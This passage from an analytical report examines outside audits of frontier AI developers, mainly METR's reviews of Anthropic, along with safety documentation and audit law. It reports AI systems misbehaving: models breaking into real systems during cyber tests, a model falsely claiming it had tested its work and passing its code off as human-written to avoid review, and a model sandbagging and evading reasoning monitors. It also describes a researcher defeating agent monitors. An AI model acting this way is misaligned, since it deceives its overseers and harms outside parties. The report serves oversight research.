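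Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions, and some of its answers revealed new problems. Its automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that reward a model for seeking power, had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff then did a basic check of those tasks, and METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. Anthropic also admitted methodological problems in a published test of whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the test had probably overstated the model's ability. METR then became slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

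### What had changed by August

METR's March review also made recommendations about practice, and those remained after the revision. METR recommended that Anthropic extend its monitoring of internal sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearly 100%. It also recommended held-out alignment tests, which staff would not use while developing a model, to make it harder to get a good result by training for the test. Anthropic could hardly have done all this in the twenty days between drafts, but it published another *Risk Report* (2026) in August.

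By then, Anthropic had apparently extended its monitoring to about half of the tokens that agents processed, according to the blog ai.rud.is (2026) in its commentary on the report. The earlier figure referred to Claude Code and the later one to agents generally, so coverage did not necessarily increase fivefold. Anthropic may also have planned the expansion before METR recommended it.

The coverage was also very uneven. Anthropic checked only a 0.2% sample in one of the settings where agents worked, and all the cyber incidents that led the company to raise its estimate of misalignment risk happened in that setting. Full monitoring might not have prevented them, but METR's advice looks better in hindsight than Anthropic's partial adoption of it.

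It is unclear whether Anthropic adopted held-out alignment tests. The company could easily settle this by confirming that the tests exist and letting a reviewer inspect how staff keep them separate, which would not compromise the tests.

The most definite change in practice followed a three-week test inside Anthropic in February and March 2026, in which a METR researcher acted in place of an AI model and tried to defeat the software that monitors the company's agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). METR thinks this would be very hard for current models, because monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately.

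Anthropic had patched some of these flaws by August, according to ai.rud.is. The company removed descriptions of specific monitoring weaknesses from the public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. This is sensible, since a model could learn from the list, but it means outsiders can't tell which flaws remain. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the patches.

An engineer can fix a flaw in a monitor in an afternoon, while monitoring every session costs money indefinitely, so it would be unfair to conclude from these cases that attacking a safeguard works and reviewing a report doesn't. But Anthropic could not resolve the researcher's finding by rewriting a paragraph, as it could with an objection to the report's text.

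### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research, but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. METR relied instead on its own tests and on the fact that the model had been publicly available for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field.

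For its main evidence, Anthropic surveyed 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest answer they could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the results would have looked just as reassuring if all 16 had put the chance at 40%.

Five employees had at first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question again, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a "no". Anthropic agreed to make another correction to the text, so METR removed the objection from an updated version of its review. METR also advised Anthropic to change how it measures risk by surveying more people, using neutral wording and offering an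 answer such as "less than 1%".

METR reached a similar judgment about Anthropic's August report, which raised the company's estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low". *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says the new estimate is probably right, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. It gives much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

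METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it appears. If the risk is low mainly because models lack certain abilities, it will rise as they gain those abilities, however well Anthropic answers objections to its reports. METR has also accepted the overall conclusion every time, so we can't tell from these reviews how Anthropic would respond to a rejection.

### METR moves into the office

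Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Anthropic had also held a veto over the March and May reviews, and had redacted little. In March, METR reworded one minor objection to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor.

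On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. This should help METR discover which questions to ask, whereas a reviewer who has only a report must rely largely on the company's judgment of what belongs in it.

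Anthropic also gave up its veto under the new arrangement. It can still require METR to redact information in narrow categories set in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the content. A Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes these terms and Anthropic's comparison of the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison overstates METR's authority, since METR is there at Anthropic's invitation and has no legal power to demand a document or order a change. thezvi points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

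Three weeks after the announcement, METR published its most detailed study so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI. The study took eleven weeks, the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

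Outside readers cannot properly check that estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. For this study, the company had the right to redact any non-public information, whereas the categories it announced in October are much narrower. METR started work in August, which may explain the difference. It is therefore too early to say whether the narrower terms will let the public see more.

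METR could at least disclose where redactions mattered. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since faster AI research is the risk under study, but it also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

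Despite the redactions, the study showed that Anthropic's public report was more reassuring than its private one. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

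METR agreed in a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. This finding ought to affect practice, because a threshold gives no early warning if a company can pass it without noticing. There seems to be no public sign yet of a change in response, but only a month has passed.

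### Incidents that Anthropic had missed

Giving METR access also helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed, before METR had published any findings from that access. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Its staff had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, they noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

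Anthropic then expanded its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Anthropic found the fourth incident itself because it had to prepare the files for METR, which supports Apollo Research's conjecture that expecting an audit makes a company more careful.

The incidents probably did more than METR to change Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced changes the company had made during August, when it was still planning METR's independent review, so METR's conclusions can't have prompted them.

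The UK AI Security Institute may also have contributed. On August 4, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions during one of its cyber tests. These actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute changed its own practice too. It had deliberately given the model internet access, which was standard in its cyber tests at the time but no longer is.

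### Eleven months without biological filters

The August risk report also disclosed a serious gap in one of Anthropic's most important safeguards, the filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic first released models with these filters in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

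It is not clear who found the gap, but Anthropic probably did, since it disclosed the gap in its own report and no outside reviewer seems to have claimed the discovery.

Several outsiders examined Anthropic's safety work during those eleven months, but none of the published work covered this question. METR's sabotage reviews covered what a model might do on its own and excluded misuse by people. A METR researcher was inside Anthropic in February and March 2026, while the filters were still off, but was there to test the monitoring of agents. METR states in its May review that it did not review the February 2026 risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons. It said it lacked the relevant expertise, so this was a reasonable choice.

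As described earlier, British and American government experts attacked Anthropic's filters and found several ways past them. Those tests could show how well a filter resists an attack, but not whether Anthropic had switched it on across all its platforms.

An earlier outside review could have found the gap with a fairly simple check. With a list of every route by which people reach the model, the reviewer could have tested each route with a harmless message that the filter should block. The check requires hardly any knowledge of biology, but it does require inside access, because only Anthropic could supply the list. METR's embedded staff could now do something similar. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that Anthropic also uses as an evaluator, could too if its assignment covers how the company deploys the filters.

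### Four companies and a break-in

METR's pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026 was broader than its reviews of Anthropic's reports. METR examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could set up a "rogue deployment", in which they run without the company's knowledge or control. The pilot focused on the companies' internal use of AI rather than on a single model before its release, which made it better suited to finding weaknesses in practice.

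Anthropic's patches to its monitoring are the clearest change that followed METR's work in this period. There seems to be no comparable public record of what Google, Meta or OpenAI changed. They may have fixed problems without disclosing it, or done nothing.

Four months later, in July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The pilot had examined this general kind of failure. METR investigated how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together.

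This kind of investigation can help a company choose the right fix. For example, if agents break out of a test to steal its answers, guarding the answers better might help, but it would do little about agents that break out for other reasons. OpenAI had taken part in the pilot, but any changes it made afterwards did not prevent the break-in.

It is hard to credit METR with any particular repair that OpenAI made after the attack. OpenAI investigated the attack itself and published a report in late August, and it had strong reasons to act without a reviewer's advice because its agents had broken into another company's systems. From late August, more cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions came to light every week or two, including others at OpenAI. Some of these cases may have happened before OpenAI made its repairs, so they don't prove that the repairs failed.

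OpenAI let outsiders attack its safeguards, as Anthropic had done earlier in the year. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misalignment. According to METR's *Updates*, they found a number of new vulnerabilities, and the results were published on October 22, three months after the break-in. Anthropic patched some of the flaws found in its equivalent test within five months. OpenAI has had six weeks since publication, and only another outside test would show whether its patches work.

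## Whether longer safety documents say more

METR's objections led Anthropic to write fuller risk reports, and the company's system cards have also grown a great deal. Extra pages help outsiders if they contain, say, the number of attempts a model had at a test or the reason a company rejected a tester's advice, but much less if they only describe the company's concern about a risk at greater length. Documentation inflation is growth in the volume of safety documents without matching growth in information that outsiders can check or act on, and a company can cause it without writing anything false.

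### Page counts

| Developer | System card | Published | Length in pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | About 120 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | About 150 |
| Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 244 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 232 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 319, later 317 |
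| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 212 |
| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | About 30 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Web page without page numbers |

The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Overview*, a wiki about that card, and the one for Opus 4.7 comes from a note titled *Why Claude Opus 4.7 System Card is 232 Pages*. The Fable 5 card had 319 pages the day after its release, according to *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), and Anthropic's revised version ends on page 317.

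Anthropic's cards more than doubled in length in about a year, but the September 2026 card was a third shorter than the June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The September card covered updates of models Anthropic had described three months earlier, so readers may have lost little.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has no page count, and its change log lists six revisions in the first four weeks, one of which added an appendix about a separate product.

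Cards grow partly because companies test more things. In the Sonnet 4.5 card, the alignment assessment took up 65 pages, or 44% of the document. The note on Opus 4.7 counts nine fields of risk and capability in that model's card, each with its own methods, examples of failures and comparisons with other models. Some of the extra length, such as results on financial and legal office work, has little to do with safety.

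A page count also doesn't show which pages are useful. The Fable 5.1 card ends with a long list of websites that Anthropic blocked to stop its models from looking up answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard questions. That list is useful because outsiders can check it for missing sites. The Fable 5 card is long, but it left out the model's size, design, training data and training methods, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Some of those omissions protect trade secrets, but training methods matter to anyone trying to judge whether a model learned to hide its reasoning.

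### What three model reports left out

Checking a report against a list of what an outsider would need to know is a better test than counting its pages. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti did this in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) for the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For most of the tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then settled disagreements and invited each company to object before finalising the results.

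At least one report met 16 of STREAM's 23 criteria fully or partly, but individual tests usually met far fewer. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's met 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. OpenAI's report was about a quarter as long as Anthropic's, but this is only weak evidence that length doesn't matter, because STREAM covers one part of each report and Anthropic spent many pages on other subjects.

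None of the reports met the other seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of how testers got the best performance out of the model, and no concrete statement of what result would have proved the company's conclusion wrong. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether any score would have worried the company.

Small omissions can change how a reader interprets a result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, which suggests that the newer model was no more dangerous. OpenAI had asked the models to pick one correct answer from several. When the test's makers required them to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. They published that harder version after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it, but it could have warned readers that the easier version might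 not register further improvement.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its earlier models but not with human experts. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind's chart showed gradual progress, and one more row with the expert scores would have made it much more alarming.

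All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, so they were marking companies against their own standard. The companies had not seen STREAM when they wrote their reports, and the researchers deliberately picked three of the more detailed ones. The results show that good reporting was possible in 2025, since most criteria were met by at least one company, but they don't show whether the much longer cards of 2026 do better.

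### Who tested the model, and with what access

STREAM mostly concerns the test, while *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) covers the circumstances around it, such as who the evaluators were, what access they had and who paid them. The researchers drew up nine items from 25 earlier papers and used them to score 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside evaluators, dated 2023 to early 2025. Each item received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information or 2 for a thorough account. The scores measured openness rather than quality, so a report could earn a 2 by admitting that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

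The average score was 0.86. The reports scored fairly well on their limitations (1.30) and on what the evaluators had tested (1.25), but badly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Thirteen of the 20 reports gave no information about access, and 17 gave none about selection or payment.

Those are the details an outsider most needs to interpret a reassuring result. Outside evaluators disclosed little more than developers did. Two reports by British and American government testers scored above average overall but gave no information about selection or payment.

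Reports by the same company also varied a lot. Four from Google DeepMind had average scores between 0.56 and 1.44, so the company evidently knew how to write a fuller report. Staufer and colleagues gave every item equal weight, which is debatable, and the most recent reports they scored predate the big increase in length.

Neither study can show documentation inflation directly, because both scored different documents once instead of following the same series over time. A direct test would apply one checklist to a series such as Anthropic's cards from May 2025 to September 2026. If the number of pages doubled, a rise from 11 to 12 criteria met would be inflation, while a rise to 20 would justify the extra pages.

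### Promises that nobody can check

Safety frameworks, unlike system cards, are supposed to tell outsiders what a company will do later. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They published all 780 scores, each with the supporting text, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

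Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the industry on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a company at the median could have tripled its score by adopting practices already in use. The gap between the median and the combined best practices was widest for governance (who makes decisions and who checks them), where the median was 20% and the combined best practices would have scored 75%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

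Vague wording accounted for much of the frameworks' weakness. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words like "severe" without explaining how to measure severity. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken such promises. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as tools for a company's own planning than as a way to hold it to account.

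Comparing a young industry with nuclear power may be unfair, as the researchers partly concede. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it. A careful company with a short, honest framework could score below a careless one that had copied every item on the list.

### Did ranking companies raise disclosure?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project, has scored developers on 100 yes-or-no items about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. In October 2023, the ten companies it covered averaged 37 out of 100. Seven months later, the average was 58 on the same items.

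The index itself caused much of that rise. For the first edition, the researchers searched for public information. For the second, they asked the companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed previously unpublished information on about 17 items on average. This is unusually direct evidence that being ranked led companies to disclose more, although part of the increase came from the new method, which made information easier to find. It doesn't show that the companies changed their practices, since a company can describe its training data without changing it.

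In the 2025 edition, the average fell to 40. The researchers concluded that transparency had deteriorated, but they had also revised the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages are not directly comparable. Measuring how far disclosure fell would require scoring the same companies on the same items. High scores were still possible on the revised items, since IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney both scored 14.

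Improvements in disclosure can also lapse without anyone withdrawing a document, because companies replace their models every few months. Readers can learn little about the training data of this year's model from a full account of last year's.

### Scores for conduct

Some studies try to score what companies do instead of what they disclose. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments to the White House on testing their models, protecting them from theft, reporting on risks and other matters. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues broke these commitments into 30 items and gave each company a 1 or a 0 on each, based on what it had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed about three quarters of the time, and the whole team discussed the rest.

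OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of a little over 50%. Apple had signed only in July 2024, five months before the cut-off. The average for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let a thief run it, was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies fit only the lower figure.)

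A score of zero meant the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so the 17% doesn't show that companies left their models unguarded. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of security measures could help a thief. Some of the 11 companies don't mainly develop models. A company with good security could have raised its score by publishing a page about access controls it already had.

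High scores can be equally misleading. Fourteen companies received full scores for marking AI-generated sound and images, often because they made no models that produce either. Meta earned the child-protection point for its partnerships with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Even when a company kept a promise, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether it would have done the same without one. They recommend that companies report within six months what they did to meet each commitment.

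The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index acknowledges the same difficulty. It assumes that official reports are truthful, and often cannot distinguish a company that does little from one that discloses little. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh after failing for the first time to return the institute's survey. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. The reviewers also found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, which could mean that it had none or that it had not described one. xAI's fall probably reflects both its conduct and its lack of disclosure, but the grade doesn't separate them.

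The companies did not write all of the evidence in the index. The section on current harms uses other organisations' safety tests of the models, along with companies' records on incidents, privacy and military work. In that section, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a C−, ahead of Meta's D−, although Meta ranked above both overall. This suggests that a ranking based on tests would differ from one based on documents, but it does not prove that Meta's models are less safe, because the section's grades cover more than test results.

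### Commitments weakened after publication

A published promise is most useful to outsiders if the company can't quietly change it. Stelling and colleagues found revised frameworks that were less specific or less demanding than the versions they replaced, without a clear justification. Companies sometimes have good reasons to revise a rule, such as when a test has become too easy. But if a company publishes neither a list of changes nor its reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether it had a good reason or was backing away from its promise.

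Some of the four companies that weakened or dropped their pledges to pause now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to announce any such change. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and the head of Google DeepMind expressed support for a pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that each wanted other well-resourced companies to stop at the same time, under rules that everyone could verify, and that none offered to stop first.

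The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will carry on, and the world will face the same danger with worse safeguards. This is a serious argument against pausing alone, but it doesn't explain why these companies promised something they would later consider unwise, since they also had competitors when they made the original pledges. A rule that lets each company relax its safeguards when another does can also lower standards across the industry without any company breaking its own framework.

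Commitments on military work changed in the same direction. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all banned military uses at first, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

Laws may encourage cautious wording. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives the developer a reason both to keep its promises and to promise less. The developer would take the least risk by publishing a longer framework that commits it to fewer definite actions.

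### What happened to American company reports

Securities regulators have dealt with this problem for much longer. Large American companies file an annual report, the 10-K, on their business, finances and risks. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence used software to sort the text of these reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The typical report roughly doubled in length over that period. It also became more repetitive and harder to read, with more text carried over from the year before, more boilerplate (standard wording that could appear in any company's report) and a smaller share of hard information.

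New requirements from accounting and securities regulators explained most of the growth. Nearly all of it was in three topics: the valuation of assets, internal controls and risk factors. Risk factors are the closest of the three to a safety document. A company's lawyers have good reason to warn about every risk they can imagine, since an investor might sue over one they left out, and they have little reason to delete a warning.

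AI system cards don't yet follow this pattern closely. Anthropic's cards contain plenty of specific results, and the one for Fable 5.1 was much shorter than the one for Fable 5. Frameworks and risk reports seem more likely to follow it, because they are mostly prose and because California and the EU now attach legal duties to frameworks. Passages that hardly change between editions and could describe any developer would be warning signs.

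### What the detail has been good for

Companies have used their long documents to disclose some embarrassing failures. Anthropic revealed in a risk report that its biological filters had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months. Its Fable 5 card describes the model falsely claiming to have tested a piece of work from end to end, and trying to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review.

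OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers told the model to evade the software that reads its reasoning, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI added that the model violated safety restrictions less often overall. A company that wanted only to reassure people would have left out the monitoring problems. Evaluators can act on this disclosure by relying less on the model's written reasoning.

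Few people read a 300-page card, but one careful reader may be enough for an important passage to be noticed. The day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Jonathon Ready drew attention to a passage in its card about a safeguard that made the model less effective when people asked for help developing advanced language models, without letting them know. Anthropic later changed the safeguard to send such requests to an Opus model instead, and recorded the change in the card's list of revisions.

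The timing suggests that criticism contributed, but the revision note gives no reason for the change and credits nobody. The Belfer Center's researchers would therefore not count the change as a response to an outside finding. Without the passage in the card, though, Ready would have had much less information to work with.

Comparing editions of a safety document may reveal more than reading any one of them. *Lazy Prices* (2020), a finance paper by Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, found that companies that substantially reworded their reports tended to have worse share returns afterwards, and that investors mostly missed the changes when they came out. AI companies could make such comparisons much easier by listing every change, and some already do. A day after publishing its Mythos Preview *System Card* (2026), Anthropic corrected the card's account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside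 evaluator, to match the latest version of Eleos's report. It also removed a quotation it had attributed to the wrong model.

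## How payment, access and powers shape what auditors can change

A careful reader can notice that a company has reworded a safety document, but can't see what the company left out or make it fix anything. An auditor's ability to do either depends largely on who selects and pays them, what they may see, whether the company must respond, and who checks the response. American lawmakers and the White House settled some of these points for frontier AI in 2026. Their rules are too new for anyone to have measured the effects, so we can only infer the likely effects from the rules' design.

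### Binding duties and pledges

Illinois went further than any other state with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, which became law in July 2026. California and New York already made large developers publish safety information, and Illinois added an annual audit by an independent third party, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues. The audit duty starts on January 1, 2028, a year after the act itself takes effect, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

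Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework and say how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts such disclosure laws, which rely on documents developers write themselves, with the independent verification that Illinois requires.

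Two newer California measures regulate the auditors instead. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 bars anyone not on a state register from selling or conducting AI audits. This description comes from *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such laws and testified on both measures.

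Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the code sets out a way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds developers whether or not they sign.

The White House accord is a two-page pledge that President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on September 29, 2026. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). It had no deadlines until December 3, when the White House published the dates that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

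| Measure | Force | Outside examination | Duty to publish | Duty to fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; audits from January 1, 2028 | Annual compliance audit by a third party that the developer retains | Framework, model reports and audit results | Must implement its own framework; penalties for violations |
| California SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | None required | Framework and model reports | Fines for violating its own framework |
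| California SB 813 | Binding on a state agency | Standards for verification organisations | None for developers | None for developers |
| California AB 1405 | Binding on auditors | Only registered auditors may work | None for developers | None for developers |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary to sign; the AI Act behind it is binding | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | Mostly reports to the regulator; some public summaries | Must reduce systemic risks |
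| White House accord | Pledge | Hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit | None | Pledge to remedy the problems that auditors find |

The accord's other deadlines cover work inside the companies. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

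### Who selects and pays the auditor

Under both SB 315 and the accord, the company hires its own auditor. Plants in Gujarat also hired their own auditors when those auditors were inventing pollution readings. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) attributes the companies' influence to the information they hold. An evaluator needs data, logs and access to the model, and the company can set conditions on what to test, who tests it and what to publish.

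Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay should never depend on the audit's result, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor paid a flat fee may still want next year's contract. In January 2026 they asked for progress by the end of the year towards ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company. Neither SB 315 nor the accord makes progress towards this.

Financial auditing limits this pressure by treating a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. That rule would be difficult to apply here, because an evaluator that earned all its income equally from the accord's six companies would get about 17% from each, above both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

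Professional assurance firms see the missing rules on independence as the accord's main weakness. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't say who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An assessor could examine controls it had helped design. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would probably gain business if companies had to use accredited firms, but the criticism is correct. Two companies could keep the same pledge with audits of very different quality, and outsiders might not be able to tell which audit was better.

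The Transparency Coalition argues that reputation keeps paid auditors honest, and cites the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. But the fear of collapse did not stop Andersen from approving them. Large accounting firms have done most of the European platform audits so far, and they mostly declined to judge the algorithms.

A non-profit auditor that charges no fee has no contract to lose, but Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access. A company that disliked a review could decline to invite the reviewers back, possibly without anyone outside hearing about it. Non-profits also depend on donors, who may not want to pay for an annual audit of every large developer. A levy on developers, paid into a common fund, could finance those audits without letting any company choose or drop its auditor.

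### What the auditor may see

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Several authors work for evaluators or assurance firms, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which could get more work if the proposal succeeded. The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could detect | What an auditor would miss | Estimated cost |
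|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; can query several versions of one system and see a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's inner workings, plus internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
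| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models, with authority to examine any process | Most concealment and corner-cutting; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret models without safeguards | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

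The step from level 1 to level 2 matters most for telling practice from paperwork. A level 1 auditor largely accepts what the company says, so a company with good documents and careless habits could pass. A level 2 auditor reruns some of the company's tests, reads its decision records and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. The auditor also checks that the model being examined is the one customers are using.

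Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for leading companies. They thought level 2 would be possible by mid-2026, while levels 3 and 4 still needed technical research. They count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's later eleven-week study at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, but it covered only one subject.

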